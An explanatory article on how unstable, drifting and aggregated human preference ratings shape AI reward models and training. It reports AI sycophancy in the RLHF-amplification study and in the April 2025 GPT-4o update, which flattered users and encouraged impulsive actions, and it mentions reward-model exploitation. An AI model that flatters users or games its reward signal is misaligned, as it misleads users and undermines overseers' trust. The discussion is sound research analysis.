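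Ghafouri and colleagues first examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which a person rated identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

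These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reason to have a preference about such replies.

Some of the 44 cases may not involve a change over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, raters scored two answers from the same model at each turn (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). If the model wrote the same thing twice, the rater scored identical answers together. That could explain why one person scored "You're welcome" at both 100 and 50, since people usually say thank you late in a conversation. Someone who sees two identical answers may assume that the task is to favour one. Raters also used a slider that hid the numbers,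 so they couldn't deliberately repeat an earlier score.

An appendix to Ghafouri and colleagues' paper gives a much larger figure for PRISM, where about 55% of similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. But that comparison appears to match prompts without requiring the same answer. PRISM's raters scored up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, and they were meant to score good and bad answers differently.

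The second dataset was *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 different prompts. No prompts were repeated, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs with similar meanings. On three pairs that they considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%). The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, so some of the difference came from raters as a group reacting to the wording, not from individual noise. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably see some differences between them.

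This is good evidence that wording matters and that some ratings are unstable, but it doesn't show that ratings often reflect no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on, and they leave open how common non-attitudes are.

### Whom does the filter remove?

Their best-known result is that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of *PluriHarms* prompts. Everything here depends on how they measured inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

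inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 counts as evidence of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. No repeat ratings enter the formula. Two invented raters show why that matters:

| Prompt | Dana's harm score | Eli's harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, harmless question | 90 | 10 |
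| Privacy, dangerous request | 90 | 90 |
| Finance, harmless question | 10 | 10 |
| Finance, dangerous request | 10 | 90 |

Dana reacts to the topic and ignores what the prompt asks for. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is zero and she looks perfectly consistent. Eli distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous requests, so his scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. With more prompts, his ratio would be close to 1, even if he gave the same scores every time he was asked. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so careful raters have good reason to vary their scores within a theme.

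The filter kept raters whose ratio was below the median, so it removed about half of the panel rather than a few erratic people. The raters it kept gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the raters it removed. In their summary, Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difference as the shift that filtering causes, but moving from the whole panel to its stricter half would raise the average by only about half as much. Strict raters may also look consistent partly because their scores cluster at the top of the scale.

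The 18.6% headline figure also calls for caution because it may combine two separate comparisons. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took the majority label, using a score of 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the low-inconsistency half of raters reversed 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the other half reversed 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%.

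Either way, labels would change if a project swapped its panel for the stricter half for any reason. The dataset draws 84% of its prompts from the middle of its harm scale, where a small shift can move a score across the cutoff. It would be useful to compare the filter with dropping a random half of the raters, and then with dropping a random half with the same average strictness as the filtered group. If the labels changed as often in the second case as with the original filter, strictness rather than consistency would explain the result.

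Ghafouri and colleagues found no sign that the filter singles out a demographic group. Among 97 raters, background, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, though the researchers couldn't rule out small effects. The filter removes permissive raters, some of whom may hold a considered minority view, and it can also remove thoughtful raters like Eli.

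Real repeats would be a fairer basis for filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Even 20 repeats is a small sample. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run has about a 9% chance of doing so on 13 or fewer of 20 repeats, which would look like a poor record. Raters should also all repeat the same outputs, or those who happen to get the borderline cases will seem careless.

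### Four sources of drift

When the unsafe share rises or falls over several months, at least four things may have changed:

| What changed | Invented example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs | A new version of the chatbot gives more medical advice | Re-rate old outputs alongside new ones |
| The raters | Nurses replace students on the panel | Have old and new raters judge the same outputs |
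| The instructions | The guidelines now mention drug interactions | Randomly give raters the old or new guidelines |
| The standard in a rater's mind | After months of mild cases, a rater takes offence more easily | Have the same raters re-rate the same outputs under the same instructions |

The rating tool can affect labels, so it counts as part of the instructions. In *MultiOrg* (2024), two people marked lab-grown tissue in microscope images at two different times. The person whose working setup changed between rounds was less consistent. Both had started from labels suggested by software, and some of those suggestions apparently remained after the first round because nobody deleted them.

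Practice can also change a rater. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a test for this in which people label the same texts before and after their main work on a project. If they know more the second time, some of the changed labels will be improvements.

Without a design like this, the sources are hard to separate. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 when different raters labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 33 points lower when their labels were more than a day apart. Drift could explain the drop, but so could tiredness or rushing, because the later batches had the longest gaps and the raters were under growing academic pressure by then.

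### When unsafe outputs become rare

A rater's standard can shift depending on what else they have been seeing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people saw coloured dots one at a time, ranging from blue to purple, and said whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. As that share gradually fell to 6%, people began to call some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

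The same happened with social judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical. The effect persisted even when people were warned about it or were instructed and paid to resist it.

Later studies have extended the finding. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, reports an experiment in which seeing mostly thin bodies changed what women judged to be a normal weight. Researchers still want independent replication of the original experiments. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where researchers nominate studies for replication, describes the phenomenon as robust but includes a call for new data and collaborators.

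Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who search images for rare targets, such as tumours, tend to miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that low prevalence can reliably bias judgments in either direction. The direction can depend on whether people learn after each judgment if they were right. The frequency of disease in one set of images also affected decisions about the next set in *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions. A rater who has just labelled a batch of deliberate attacks on a chatbot might therefore judge ordinary conversations by a different standard.

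No one seems to have published a test of whether the same raters would give AI outputs the same labels later, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose a developer has people rate 1,000 replies from an old model and 1,000 from a safer new one. Raters catch every clearly unsafe reply, and only their labels for borderline replies are in doubt.

| Model and standard | Clearly unsafe replies | Borderline replies | Borderline replies that raters call unsafe | Measured unsafe share |
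|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 200 | 30% | 26% |
| New model, same standard | 40 | 200 | 30% | 10% |
| New model, wider standard | 40 | 200 | 60% | 16% |
| New model, narrower standard | 40 | 200 | 10% | 6% |

If the raters' idea of "unsafe" widened, the developer would report a ten-point improvement when a constant standard would have shown 16 points. If it narrowed, the developer would report 20 points. A filter trained on the new labels would also treat borderline replies differently from one trained on the old labels.

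A project may want a wider standard, since it makes sense to worry about subtler problems once the worst ones are gone. But it should decide that openly. Reminding raters to be consistent probably won't be enough, since warnings and payments helped little in Levari and colleagues' experiments. Projects that already hide attention checks among the real items could also mix in old unsafe replies, so that the proportion of unsafe replies raters see stays about the same. No one has tested whether this would keep their standards steady.

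### A drift check on fixed outputs

A project can check for drift by setting aside a fixed set of outputs and having the same raters judge it again later under the same instructions. Suppose it does this with 200 outputs:

| | "Safe" in July | "Unsafe" in July | Total in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" in January | 116 | 24 | 140 |
| "Unsafe" in January | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total in July | 124 | 76 | 200 |

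The share of outputs labeled unsafe has risen from 60 of 200 (30%) to 76 of 200 (38%). The outputs are the same, so they can't have caused the rise.

McNemar's test asks whether ordinary inconsistency could. It ignores the 168 outputs whose label stayed the same and looks at the 32 that switched. Without drift, a switch is equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 16 in each direction. The statistic is

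(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0

If there were no drift, a value this large would occur about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). The rise was eight points, with a 95% margin of about five, so the true change could be between about three and 13 points.

Rating the same outputs twice makes the test much more sensitive. If the project had rated 200 different outputs in July and found the same two percentages, p would be about 0.09, and the rise could easily be due to chance in which outputs it drew.

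But the test assumes that each switch is independent of the others. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, gives an example where they weren't. An automated judge rated 57 of the model's 100 replies usable, then 46 when it judged the identical file again. Twelve verdicts switched from usable to not usable and one switched the other way, which gives a McNemar statistic of 9.3 and a p-value of about 0.002. Two further passes gave 49 and 52 usable replies.

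Anyone who had stopped after the second pass would have reported strong evidence of drift. The judge was probably just stricter on that pass, and many borderline replies switched together. People can have strict days too, so a project should spread each round over several raters and days, and run the check at least twice before changing anything. If the unsafe share normally varies by five points between rounds, an eight-point rise is weaker evidence of drift than it would seem from the p-value.

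### Telling turnover from changed standards

Raters join and leave, so the July panel is rarely the same as the January one. Overlapping panels account for this by having some raters judge the fixed set both times and newcomers judge it in July.

Suppose half of the January panel stays and newcomers replace the rest. In both columns below, the panel's unsafe share rises from 30% to 38%, but for different reasons:

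| Share of the fixed set called unsafe | Mostly turnover | Changed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who stay, January | 30% | 30% |
| Raters who leave, January | 30% | 30% |
| Raters who stay, July | 32% | 38% |
| Newcomers, July | 44% | 38% |
| Whole panel, July | 38% | 38% |

In the first column, the figure for raters who stayed changed by only two points. If the figure for those who left would have changed by the same amount, the panel would have reached 32% without turnover, so the newcomers account for the other six points. In the second column, the newcomers agree with the raters who stayed, so turnover explains none of the change.

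The calculation depends on the remaining raters being typical of the original group. In safety work, the raters who find harmful material most upsetting may be the first to quit. Long gaps make this problem worse. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants after two years, which is a good return rate for an online study but still leaves out almost two-thirds.

### Keeping versions of labels and instructions

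None of these comparisons is possible if a project overwrites its old labels, so it should store new labels beside them. For each rating, the project needs a permanent record of the exact output and any conversation shown with it, the model version, the date, a code for the rater, and the versions of the instructions and the rating tool. For each consensus label, it should also record the aggregation method and the ratings that went into it.

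When the instructions change, the project can have a random half of its raters label the fixed set using the old version while the rest use the new one. If raters label 30% of the outputs unsafe with the old version and 38% with the new one, a chart of the unsafe share over time should show a break at the date of the change and mark the eight-point difference. Without the break, the effect of the new wording would look like a sudden decline in the chatbot's safety.

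The fixed set needs some new outputs every year, because slang changes and raters start to remember the old ones. Adding only a few at a time leaves enough old outputs for comparison. Knowledge changes too. If doctors discover next year that the painkiller interacts with a blood-pressure tablet they now consider compatible with it, raters should change their label. A note of the new finding will keep later analysts from mistaking the correction for drift.

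## What does a model learn from aggregated ratings?

A small bias in raters' judgments can have a large effect once a developer trains a chatbot on them. Training usually has two steps. In the first, the developer pools all the raters' comparisons and fits one reward model to them, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. As Liu and colleagues describe, this model is often a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its input includes the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity.

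The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the chatbot may find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot follows the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one, and the chatbot originally gives each answer half the time. The difference in scores is ln(55/45), or 0.20.

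| β | Chance that the trained chatbot flatters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this kind of amplification on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They added a user's wrong answer or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

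They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chatbot agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less often on the others. Optimisation can therefore strengthen good tendencies as well as bad ones. The questions were artificial, so we can't infer from the 30–40% how often reward models favour agreement in ordinary conversations.

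### Pooling works like a Borda count

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that in this case a single reward model ranks outputs in the same order as their Borda counts. An output's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

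This is because, as with Ash, Birch and Cedar, the best-fitting scores make each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank outputs by their actual average win rates.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
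|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

People prefer A to each rival by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. If a chatbot starts equally likely to give A or B, training with β at 10 makes it give B about 21 times as often as A.

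B is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. The classic criticism is that this rewards blandness.

The influence of C, which is nobody's first choice, is harder to defend. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, A wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind. The consensus therefore depends on which outputs people compared as well as what they prefer.

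What a model learns also depends on how often each output appears. Suppose the developer samples the answers for comparison from a chatbot that gives A and B equally often, and two copies of the same answer count as a tie. B then gets the highest score whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the samples. Chatbots often express one answer in many ways, so the number of rewordings of C could decide whether A or B wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives cases in which near-duplicates change what a model learns from standard training. A project should therefore record which alternatives raters saw and how often each one appeared.

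Raters could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely claimed that C was better than B, B's average win rate would drop to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, although most raters probably know too little about other people's preferences to act on it.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Real reward models have to score outputs that nobody has rated, so changing one score also changes others, which can cause worse failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses a proof that a simple linear reward model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

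The comparison with voting is also imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect more data.

### Other ways to combine the comparisons

A developer could take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, A would then be labeled better than both B and C, so A would come first with or without C. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of pairwise majorities they win. It treats a 60–40 result the same as a unanimous one, and it requires several ratings of each pair.

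Majorities can also form a circle, as they would if Cedar had beaten Ash. A maximal lottery handles this by giving each answer a probability, chosen so that, on average, people prefer its answers to those from any other lottery at least half the time. If the three answers in a circle beat each other by the same margin, each gets a probability of one-third. If one answer beats all the others, as A does in the example, it gets all the probability. Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery by training a chatbot against its own earlier versions, without reducing preferences to a single score per answer.

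A chatbot that always gives A would give 40% of people their least favourite answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims to align a model with each group in proportion to its size, so the chatbot would give A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. That seems reasonable for recipes, but users may not want a chatbot's moral advice to depend on chance.

Halpern and colleagues describe a weighting method that limits the effect of rewordings, so adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores. Someone still has to decide how to measure similarity, as they do when merging tags.

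None of these rules captures how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information slightly annoys them but could determine whether a poorer student can afford college. A comparison records only which answer someone prefers, and the researchers prove that no method can always use such data to rank answers correctly by their average benefit.

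Collecting more information from each rater can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater can't reveal the mix of preferences in a population, but two can under certain conditions. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A version of the new model that judged each reply by the low end of its score range preferred the harmful reply for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These results concern the reward models'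 choices, so they don't show how much safer a chatbot trained with the new model would be.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

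In its account of 2 May, OpenAI says the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

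Thumbs ratings weren't entirely new to OpenAI's training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the problem, describes them as a normal part of how it shapes its models, and says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update.

The account is good evidence of how the release process failed. The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

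User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Ratings from more users were unlikely to expose the problem, because people may like a reply that flatters them.

The account is much less informative about the cause. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't say how much weight the thumbs data had or report results from training the same update without them. It also says that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs data are therefore one of several possible causes. Training otherwise identical versions with and without each change would show how much each contributed.

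In later research, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share the misconception in the question. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from such people, so they may be especially prone to this bias. The paper doesn't test the conjecture, but researchers could do so by having both the user and a stranger rate the same replies, then comparing how often each prefers agreement to correction.

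*CharacterFlywheel* reports that users tend to click at the end of a conversation. This habit could also teach a reward model to favour farewells over useful answers.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user tests looked good. The last commitment addresses the failure most directly, because it prevents popularity from outweighing other evidence.

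### Does better aggregation produce better models?

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested whether more careful aggregation improves the trained model. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first uses a Dawid–Skene model to classify each comparison as a win for the first answer, a win for the second, or a tie. It then removes the ties and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

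At its basic setting, the published weighting formula gives a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters about 58% of the weight of a unanimous vote. Ordinary training would weight both equally.

They trained two small chatbots, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 comparisons. They added RGPO to three existing training methods, including DPO and SimPO, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows some of the win rates on ArenaHard, a test judged by an AI.

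| Chatbot, ratings and training method | Before this training | Ordinary training | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref, DPO | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen, MultiPref, DPO | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, MultiPref, SimPO | 74.4% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, DPO | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, SimPO | 36.9% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

Across all the benchmarks and training methods, RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons and worse in four. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and ten of those involved SimPO, which sometimes failed badly without RGPO. The last row shows that a large improvement over ordinary training can still leave a chatbot worse than it was before training.

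RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally. Some of its benefit might therefore come from discarding doubtful comparisons. To check this, Huang and colleagues removed the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about. With Llama and DPO, this raised the ArenaHard win rate from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half as much as RGPO did, so estimating raters' reliability seems to have helped as well.

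The evidence is limited to two datasets and to models with at most 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues say very few public datasets have several ratings for each item. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first ratings of all items as one rater's, the second ratings as another's, and so on. RGPO assumes that each comparison has a true preference. The benchmarks measure general helpfulness, so they wouldn't show whether RGPO had discounted a minority with different values.

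In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared existing ways of handling disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, with about three raters per reply. They then trained seven models on different versions of the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes.

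This supports keeping disagreement in the data, much as soft labels do. But majority voting leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 replies, while keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels. The extra training data could explain some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would repeat each majority label as many times as the reply had raters.

Ali and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with RGPO's. RGPO gives contested comparisons less weight, while their method lets opposing ratings counteract each other. Neither method treats a narrow majority as unanimous.

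Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on female participants' ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on male participants' ratings. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, so any single measure of success favours one group's standard. The differences in score therefore do not show that some groups are better raters.

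Another option is to have each group score the outputs, then combine the groups' scores during training. In a test of this approach, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports an average alignment score of 0.61 for the best method on ranking tasks, compared with 0.38 for a model trained on population averages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aggregation, because the population-average model was also trained differently, with supervised fine-tuning.

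Training a separate model for each group can leave too few ratings per model, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes. One compromise is to learn a few patterns of preference from everyone's ratings, then use a new person's answers to estimate how much each pattern applies to them.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested this on PRISM and another dataset. With fewer than ten answers from a new person, the method predicted that person's preferences 10–15% better than one pooled reward model, on a standard measure of prediction quality. A separate model for each person did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match the method. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest a project can adapt to individual raters without giving up what it learns from the crowd.
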